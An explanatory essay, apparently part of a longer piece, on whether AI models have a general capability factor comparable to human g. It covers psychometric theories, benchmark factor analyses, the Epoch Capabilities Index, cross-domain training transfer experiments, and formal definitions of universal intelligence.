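Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another psychologist, objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although such tests should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should share many processes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. A more basic weakness is that Thomson never identified the processes.

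Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. This is partly right, because adding up a person's strengths in all 100 processes gives a total that works much like a general capacity. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, the two models are also statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. An engineer who wants to improve a mind would still need to know which model is right, because increasing a single general capacity would raise every test score, whereas strengthening one of Thomson's processes would raise scores only on the tests that use it.

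### Abilities that help each other grow

Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) compares the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water might also have more fish and more kinds of plants because the parts of an ecosystem support one another, without any single "lake factor" causing all three.

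Their model borrows an equation from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability *i*, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. When growth stops, each ability has reached its own limit plus the help it gets from the others: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

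Two abilities that have limits of 50 and 80 on their own, and that help each other with a strength of 0.2, end up at 68.75 and 93.75. If the two limits vary equally across people and are unrelated, the final levels still correlate at 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38.

Mutualism is compatible with the finding that practising one skill often does little for unrelated ones, because the model needs only weak links between some of the abilities, and a few links can even be harmful. Gilles Gignac argued that if mutualism were right, correlations should build up through childhood, but he found that g is stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that his main premise was wrong, and the matter is not settled.

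### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway explain the correlations with process overlap theory, which develops Thomson's idea. In this theory, the most widely shared processes are executive ones, such as staying focused on a goal and ignoring distractions. A verbal problem needs executive and verbal processes, and a spatial problem needs executive and spatial ones. No single process has to be involved in every test.

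In Thomson's model, strength in one process makes up for weakness in another, but in process overlap theory a person has to meet each kind of demand separately, so the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. Someone who meets the executive demands of a set of problems only half the time can't solve more than about half of them, whether the problems are verbal or spatial. Someone who meets them 98 per cent of the time is limited mainly by verbal or spatial skill. Correlations between abilities should therefore be weaker among more able people, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that they are.

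The theory is vague about what the executive processes are. Conway and colleagues admit that its original version treated the executive system as a black box. The theory could also be true alongside the others, since van der Maas, Kan and colleagues think a general cause, sampling and mutualism may all contribute.

### What g predicts and what it leaves out

Conway and colleagues write that g predicts outcomes including academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. Different sets of tests also give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, if each set is varied enough, so g does not depend on the design of one test.

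But a summary can predict well without causing what it predicts. In Thomson's example, a person's total across all 100 processes would correlate at about 0.71 with performance in any job that uses a random 50 of them. An employer would find this total very useful, even though no one in the example has a general capacity.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone objected in 1938 that a single factor hides distinct abilities. He proposed a set of "primary mental abilities" that he thought were uncorrelated. They turned out to correlate, and psychologists restored a general factor above them. A modified version of his abilities roughly makes up the middle level of CHC.

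Howard Gardner went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983), which proposed separate linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligences, along with two for understanding others and oneself. Spearman's figures count against complete separation, because musical talent correlated with every school subject. But Spearman also noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, and a positive correlation allows plenty of such exceptions. Ordinary IQ tests barely measure bodily skill or understanding of other people, so a general factor from those tests can't show that these abilities correlate with the others.

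Thurstone and Gardner's point matters most at high levels of ability, where correlations between abilities are weakest and, as Kovacs and Conway note, a profile of separate abilities is especially informative compared with an overall IQ. The best experts in each field come from this range, so even among people, expertise in one field is weaker evidence of expert-level ability in others than the average correlations suggest.

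### From people to machines

Krakauer points out that people share a cognitive architecture, whereas AI models are a series of products, each designed to improve on earlier ones. AI benchmark scores can correlate too, as his own study found, but the cause may be quite different.

Each explanation of g makes the correlation between human abilities depend on something a machine might lack. In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they share processes. If machines had ten separate modules, one for each test and each with 50 processes of its own, and the quality of each module varied independently from machine to machine, the correlations would be zero. If one component determined most of a machine's performance on every test, the correlations might be stronger than in people. If mutualism is right, a machine's abilities would have to help each other develop during training to produce the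 human pattern. If process overlap is right, a machine that never lost focus would lack the human bottleneck, though it might have another.

Human correlations also give no information about abilities that all test-takers have to the same degree. Almost every adult can recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle, for example. Because people hardly differ on this task, it contributes almost nothing to g. A machine could therefore do very well on the tests that do contribute to g and still be unable to recognise the chair.

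Even in people, abilities that correlate across individuals don't always rise together over time. Kovacs and Conway describe gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on some tests of fluid reasoning, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Some defenders of g reply that these gains were in specific abilities and left g unchanged. If they are right, one ability can improve a lot while others barely change, even when the brain's basic design stays the same.

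## Whether AI models share a general factor

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at coding and reading comprehension, the scores correlate, and researchers can analyze them with the same statistics they use for human test scores. The correlations are mostly positive and usually stronger than those among human scores. Whether this supports the arrival premise depends on what causes the correlations.

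### The factor studies

The early studies covered models that are now obsolete. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word). The largest accounted for 33 per cent of the variance and the smallest for 17 per cent. But the three-factor model fitted the data badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. The factors also correlated with one another, which a general factor could explain, as in the CHC model of human abilities.

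Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample of 591 models, chosen from 3,862 on a public leaderboard by discarding near-duplicates. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They had expected to find four broad abilities beneath it, but that statistical model failed, so they used one with the general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The tests covered a narrow range of abilities. None measured spatial ability, and the three scores for specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. Such repetition makes a general factor look stronger.

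More recent studies also find one dominant factor, though its share of the variance differs a lot between studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, published in 2026, reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

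In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component accounted for only about half the variance. The benchmarks listed as contributing most to it all contributed positively. A second component was barely larger than chance would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and poor at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

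The highest figure comes from Krakauer, who found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models with scores on all five of his main tests. He also grouped models by release date and described a rise and fall of the general factor. On four tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven released in the following months, and 64 per cent among four released later.

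The last of these figures is almost useless as evidence. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times to see what chance could produce. With seven models and four tests, the first component of the shuffled data explained at least 64 per cent of the variance about one time in 20, and it would do so more often with only four models. Between the two earlier periods, with seven models in each and five tests, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent. This is better evidence that models have become more specialised, but another seven models might easily have given a different result.

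### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general capability. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A logistic (S-shaped) curve links them:

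expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability near that point raises the score a lot, but models with capability far above or below the benchmark's difficulty all score close to 100 or 0 per cent.

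Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the exponent on WeirdML is −0.08 × (150 − 145.4), or −0.368, so its expected score is 1/(1 + 0.692), or 59 per cent. The same model should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

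The index has to work backwards from scores to capabilities. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on both benchmarks. Solving the equation for C gives 156.0 from WeirdML and 149.4 from ARC-AGI, but the index allows only one capability per model. Minimising the squared errors gives a value of about 150.6, which predicts 60 per cent on WeirdML and 75 per cent on ARC-AGI. The model therefore did 10 points better than predicted on WeirdML and 5 points worse on ARC-AGI.

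Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares some with other models. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales all other values to match.

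One number per model predicts the scores well, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues assumed a single capability for simplicity, and they say real capabilities depend on a range of skills. The prediction errors reflect some of these skills. Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

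According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models have scored higher in software engineering than their general score. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general score. Epoch gets each field's scores by refitting the models' capability using only that field's benchmarks. It then rescales the scores so that every field improves at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether AI is progressing faster in mathematics or in software.

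### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes different work to improve. Developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

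One shared ability and several separate abilities can produce the same scores. Suppose a company releases a model every year, and its scores in law, coding and chemistry are all 40 in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. The company may have improved one ability on which all three subjects depend. Or three teams may each have added 10 points a year to one subject and nothing to the others. Either way, the scores correlate perfectly and a single component accounts for all the variance.

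The difference matters for the arrival premise because it is only in the deep world that a fourth ability, such as judging a group's mood, would have improved without a team working on it.

Some AI systems have been good at a single task, and others at many. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

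Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on software work, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one general ability were enough for all of them. But they might buy this material even if training generalised well, so their spending isn't conclusive.

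One could also give models a test unlike anything they have trained on and see whether the scores still correlate with general capability. Epoch points out that this is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, so the well-known "unusual" tests are not a fair sample.

### How unrelated abilities come to correlate

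Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can create a strong correlation between scores on different tests. Suppose average scores on a law test and a chess test both rise by 10 points a year over five yearly generations of models. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and law and chess scores are uncorrelated. When all five generations are pooled, the two scores are still strongly correlated.

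Across all five generations, the yearly improvement adds a variance of 200 to each test, because the numbers 1 to 5 have a variance of 2 and each step is 10 points (2 × 10²). Differences within generations add another 100, for a total of 300. The two tests share only the yearly improvement, so they correlate at 200/300, or 0.67. This is close to Epoch's median for benchmarks from different categories, even though the two abilities are unrelated.

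Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in real scores on a test of school arithmetic and 72 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. Two tests with these trends and no other connection would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. If release date accounted for 60 per cent of the variance on each of five otherwise unrelated tests, the first component would account for 68 per cent of the total variance. When Krakauer removed the time trend from his five tests, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release date explains only part of the general factor.

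Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size. A company may sell a large model alongside a small, cheap one, and the large one will usually score higher on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size. A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, so a factor that is meant to measure intelligence but measures size lacks construct validity.

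Kearns proposed a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several abilities, and these abilities, together with measurement error, produce its benchmark scores. When applied to results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor models. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method that estimates abilities from scores without allowing for measurement error.

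The correlations are still meaningful. Making a model larger improves many abilities at once, as we would expect if those abilities shared an underlying cause. But a larger model gets better at what its training data contain, and size may do little for a skill missing from those data.

Overlap in the training data has a similar effect. Most language models are trained on much the same internet text. A model that learns more from it will score higher in both history and chemistry, even though knowing history doesn't help with chemistry.

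Developers also know which benchmarks reviewers and customers look at and can train for them. If they all work on the same 20 tests, the companies with the most money and skill will tend to lead on all 20. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models for this reason and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, target benchmarks more aggressively.

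### Abilities that a factor analysis misses

The ADeLe Team, researchers with a rival evaluation method, think factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. They argue that it works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling a wide range of tests. AI models change every few months, and the benchmarks are a much narrower selection. The general factor can therefore change when the sample of models or the tests change. They make the same complaint about ECI, whose scale depends on which other models and benchmarks it includes.

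They also point out that factor analysis misses abilities that every model has, just as g leaves out what nearly all adults can do. It also misses abilities that every model lacks, so a general factor can't show that models have all the abilities that matter.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged profiles, though the team calls these claims inconsistent. Factor analysis ignores the average score on each test. Suppose models score between 85 and 95 in law and between 5 and 15 at reading clock faces, and those that do better in law always do better at reading clocks. One factor accounts for all the variation among them, yet every model is excellent at law and very poor at reading clocks. Models can therefore share a strong general factor and still score far below people on many tests, and putting people on the same scale may require more than one dimension.

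The ADeLe method starts with a list of 18 abilities rather than extracting factors from scores. It rates how much of each ability a question demands, then measures how well a model performs as each demand increases. For 15 models, the resulting profiles predicted success on questions from unfamiliar tasks with an accuracy between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The same ratings show that benchmarks often require abilities other than the ones they are meant to test. Of 14 benchmarks, none scored above 40 per cent for how well the abilities required matched the abilities intended, and nine scored zero. Scores on tests that share unintended demands will correlate even if the abilities they are meant to measure are unrelated, much as in Thomson's sampling model.

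### Training on one subject and testing on others

Experiments can distinguish the two explanations better than benchmark tables can. Researchers can train a model on only one kind of problem and test whether it improves at everything, as the deep explanation predicts, or only at that kind of problem, as the contingent one predicts.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes its successful approaches more likely. This method works especially well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

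Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight Chinese model, on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on detailed solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 30 to 41 per cent on a coding benchmark and from 43 to 58 per cent on graduate-level science, and slightly improved its instruction-following. Fine-tuning improved its science score almost as much, but its coding score fell from 30 to 22 per cent and its instruction-following score from 69 to 42. The researchers also tested more than 20 existing models that were strong in mathematics, and in most of them the gains had not carried over to other fields.

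The results of reinforcement learning seem to favour the deep explanation, but they depend on which abilities one tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and tested each copy on all four. The logic problems involved working out who is lying, and the puzzles were of 36 different types. The table shows the gains in percentage points, followed by a comparison calculated from them:

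| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |
| Average gain from other fields, as a share of the gain from direct training | 82% | 50% | 11% | 12% |

Mathematics fits the deep world, since training on anything improves it almost as much as training on mathematics does. Logic and puzzles are much closer to the contingent world. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text contained a lot of mathematics, a fair amount of science, and little like the logic problems and puzzles. Further training of any kind could then bring out mathematical ability the model already had, but it had to learn the other skills directly.

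Other work supports this interpretation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning often activates abilities a model already has and adds little new knowledge. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning mainly restored reasoning ability that the model had lost during earlier fine-tuning. Both results could hold even if skill in one subject were distinct from skill in another.

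A result in *REASONING GYM* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8 per cent, although the model remained poor at the games. The paper suggests that a skill at satisfying constraints carried over to algebra. But a model that barely learned the games can't have acquired much skill from them, so it may have learned something simpler, such as a habit of working methodically or of giving the answer in the required form.

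Training a model in one field can also make it worse in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score dropped from 38 to 25 per cent. This would not happen if a single ability governed performance in every field.

Two experiments from the second half of 2026 also found that training on one skill had uneven effects on others. In *ROSS* (2026), further training of a larger Qwen model on mathematics improved all its scores for writing code and following instructions. Training on code changed its mathematics scores little, with a loss of 1.8 points on one competition and gains of 1.6 and 2.7 on two others. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six social settings, two of which involved haggling over prices. Training on either haggling task greatly improved performance on the other. But the model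 that specialised in one of them, and scored 0.84 on it, had almost no average gain across the other five settings. Because those five included the other haggling task, where it improved, its average score on the remaining four must have fallen slightly.

These models were all fairly small, and abilities may transfer more widely in the largest ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also notes that research on reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly trained and tested models on problems with checkable answers. There is much less evidence on whether practice at mathematics improves a model's taste in fiction or its judgement about people.

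The experiments therefore favour a mix of the two explanations. Broad training on text gives a model many abilities at once, and practice in one field can bring out other abilities it already partly has. For abilities that the text covers poorly, the contingent explanation fits better, and developers have to train each one more or less directly.

This weakens the arrival premise but does not rule out a system that has every ability. Yang and colleagues also trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together. It scored 80, 40 and 95 per cent, compared with 83, 38 and 88 per cent for three models each trained on one subject, so combining the subjects lowered only the mathematics score. Epoch AI likewise expects AI to keep improving across the board, even in a contingent world, for as long as developers can afford to work on everything.

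But the abilities that rise together would then be the ones developers choose to work on. A model that overtakes people in mathematics, coding and science in the same year may have made no progress on an ability that customers haven't asked for and benchmarks don't measure.

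## What "general" means without a human yardstick

A general factor can only be as general as the tests it is derived from. One way to avoid choosing tests is to define intelligence over every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do this for any agent, including people, flies and chess programs. They condensed many experts' definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then made that range as wide as they could.

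### A score over all computable environments

Their formula gives every agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.
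- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

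Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

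IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on universal intelligence, because chess is only one environment and has a tiny weight. A crude program that remembers which actions led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, but they thought some machine learning algorithms might do better, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. A machine could therefore exceed people in universal intelligence and still be worse than them at most human work.

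### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described a few years earlier. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and initially gives each one the weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted that observation well and lowers the others. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

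No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and even if one could, comparing all possible futures would take far too long. Real programs can approximate AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat it as the far end of a continuum that runs from AGI through superintelligence. But they note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly increasing computing power to make steady gains.

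AIXI also starts out knowing nothing about Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues reply to such comparisons that AIXI is a learning method, so a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI will eventually outperform it as the set gets broader.

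However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no agent, including AIXI, dominates another across all computable environments. If a person and a superintelligence act differently in some situation, one possible environment leads them both to that situation, then gives full reward forever to anyone who does what the person does and nothing to anyone else. So a machine can exceed humans in "every ability" only if the phrase refers to a narrower set of tasks that excludes some computable environments.

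### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. To define K, Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine, a simple theoretical computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translator, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of the translator. But a translator of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change how agents rank, though they expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

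Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. They constructed an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none, then chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. Someone who knows AIXI's first move can design the environment so that AIXI gets the low score. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that this measure of intelligence, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

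The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction. A predictor receives the right answer after each guess, so a bad choice causes only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its initial weights make every alternative look disastrous, it may never try one and never learn that it was wrong.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the standard would still have to be chosen. This requirement may not exclude many contrived machines either. One that Leike and Hutter describe makes AIXI follow a fixed routine for as long as AIXI expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet this machine needs only 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program.

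*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence involves making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor itself. The formula has the same problem as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y, because it replaces a choice of weights with a choice of programming language, and two reasonable people could still choose differently. Any sensible language would rank a flexible learner above Deep Blue. It is much less clear that all sensible languages would produce the same ranking of a person and a language model, since each is better than the other at many things.

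### Why no learner is best at everything

The No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out general learning altogether. Suppose a program has studied some labelled photographs and must now answer yes or no for two new ones. There are four possible pairs of answers. The table shows how many answers two different predictions get right:

| True answers | Predicts yes, yes | Predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|
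| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two predictions also average one out of two, because each photograph's true answer is yes in two rows and no in the other two. If all four rows are equally likely whatever the earlier photographs showed, studying them carefully is no better than tossing a coin. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner averages 50 per cent on unseen cases across all yes-or-no problems.

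The same counting works when there are more than two possible answers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an example with 19 possible values and 16 unseen cases. About 288 quintillion rules fit the known data, and for each unseen case, exactly one in 19 of those rules gives any particular value.

The theorems show that no learner can beat chance in every possible world or generalise without assuming anything about the world. They still allow a learner that beats people at every task people care about, because the theorems don't specify which problems actually come up.

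Real problems have far more pattern than problems drawn at random from all possible ones. Almost all random strings of bits have no pattern that could be used to compress them, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets compress far more than this, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even in subjects they were not designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks still generalised to unseen cases, although the images had no spatial pattern. One learner that can represent many rules but is biased towards simple ones can therefore do well in many fields.

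Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* explains that the standard version of the theorem holds only when all the problems in a set are equally likely and shuffling the answers of any problem produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet these conditions. For example, shuffling all the heights on a map of the Alps would produce a landscape unlike any on Earth, where a climber could no longer assume that the ground near a peak is high.

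The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives more weight to simple environments. That weighting also makes the score depend on the choice of programming language. A general learner has to assume something about the world, and its success depends on whether the world fits that assumption.

### Doing a task and learning it

The computer scientist François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is not skill itself but efficiency in acquiring new skills. His definition takes four things into account:

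- the scope of tasks, or how wide a range the system has to master
- priors, meaning what it knows before it starts
- experience, meaning how much practice or data it gets
- generalisation difficulty, or how much the new tasks differ from what it has already seen.

Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten million. They have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided its programmers did not build in more chess knowledge. A large enough table of memorised answers could pass almost any fixed test without being able to learn anything new. Legg and Hutter would not object to this, since they wrote that they did not care how an agent works if it succeeds across a huge range of environments.

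The ranking of two systems can depend on how long they are tested. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn and sticks to it. Another spends 80 turns exploring, earning an average of only 0.2 points per turn, and then earns 1 point on every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent leads by 90 points to 36. The second catches up at turn 640 and leads after that.

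"Exceeds humans at everything" can mean that a system already does every task better than people, or that it could learn to do any task better than they do. A system that fits the second meaning might be worse than a child at most tasks when its developers release it.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his example of chess, which people play badly because they have too little memory to search through many lines of play. Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* reports his further remark that people feel general because they can't imagine the problems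 they are unable to think about.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, than that they play it imperfectly.

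LeCun and three colleagues then expanded his argument into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that even Magnus Carlsen is only good at chess by human standards, and argue that every popular definition of AGI fails in one of three ways. Definitions that cover all computable tasks are not feasible, those that cover human tasks are not really general, and others give no way to measure progress.

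Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) has been proposed as a replacement for AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. Its proponents doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it would not matter if brains were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

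There are 2⁵⁰ ways to answer 50 yes-or-no questions. A rule that assigns a yes or no to each set of answers usually has no pattern, so storing it takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 141 terabytes. A mind with 100 terabytes of memory could not hold even one typical rule of this kind, but neither could a computer with that much memory, including one that runs an SAI. Almost all of these rules are random lists that nobody would want to learn. People could be limited to a tiny share of possible problems and still be able to learn most of the useful ones, so the number of rules they can't learn does not show that human intelligence is narrow in a way that matters.

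Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weak evidence of generality, because a programmable calculator with unlimited memory is also a Turing machine. A system that can follow any program also can't necessarily discover the right one from data. Suppose a chess program takes ten billion steps to choose a move. A person could carry out those steps with pencil and paper, but at one step per second it would take 317 years. Nobody would say that this person plays chess as well as the program. Hassabis's observation that humans invented chess, science and aircraft is better evidence, because it concerns what people have managed to do with the time and memory they have.

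Goldfeder and colleagues also rely too heavily on No Free Lunch. They argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be a serious problem if the tasks had nothing in common, but learning one real task often helps with others. In Yang and colleagues' training experiments, one model that learned three subjects did about as well as three specialists. Specialists may still win where performance has to be as high as possible. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and say that an AI that does this should not also fold laundry. But a system can exceed people at both tasks without beating the best specialist at either.

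The complaint that human abilities are not "really" general is mostly about the word, which doesn't usually mean "universal". A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. SAI must be able to exceed humans at any task they can do, which is a higher bar than matching a typical adult on most tasks. Its main concession is that the system may learn each task first. Without a time limit on that learning, the requirement is almost as easy to satisfy as Hassabis's claim about Turing machines.

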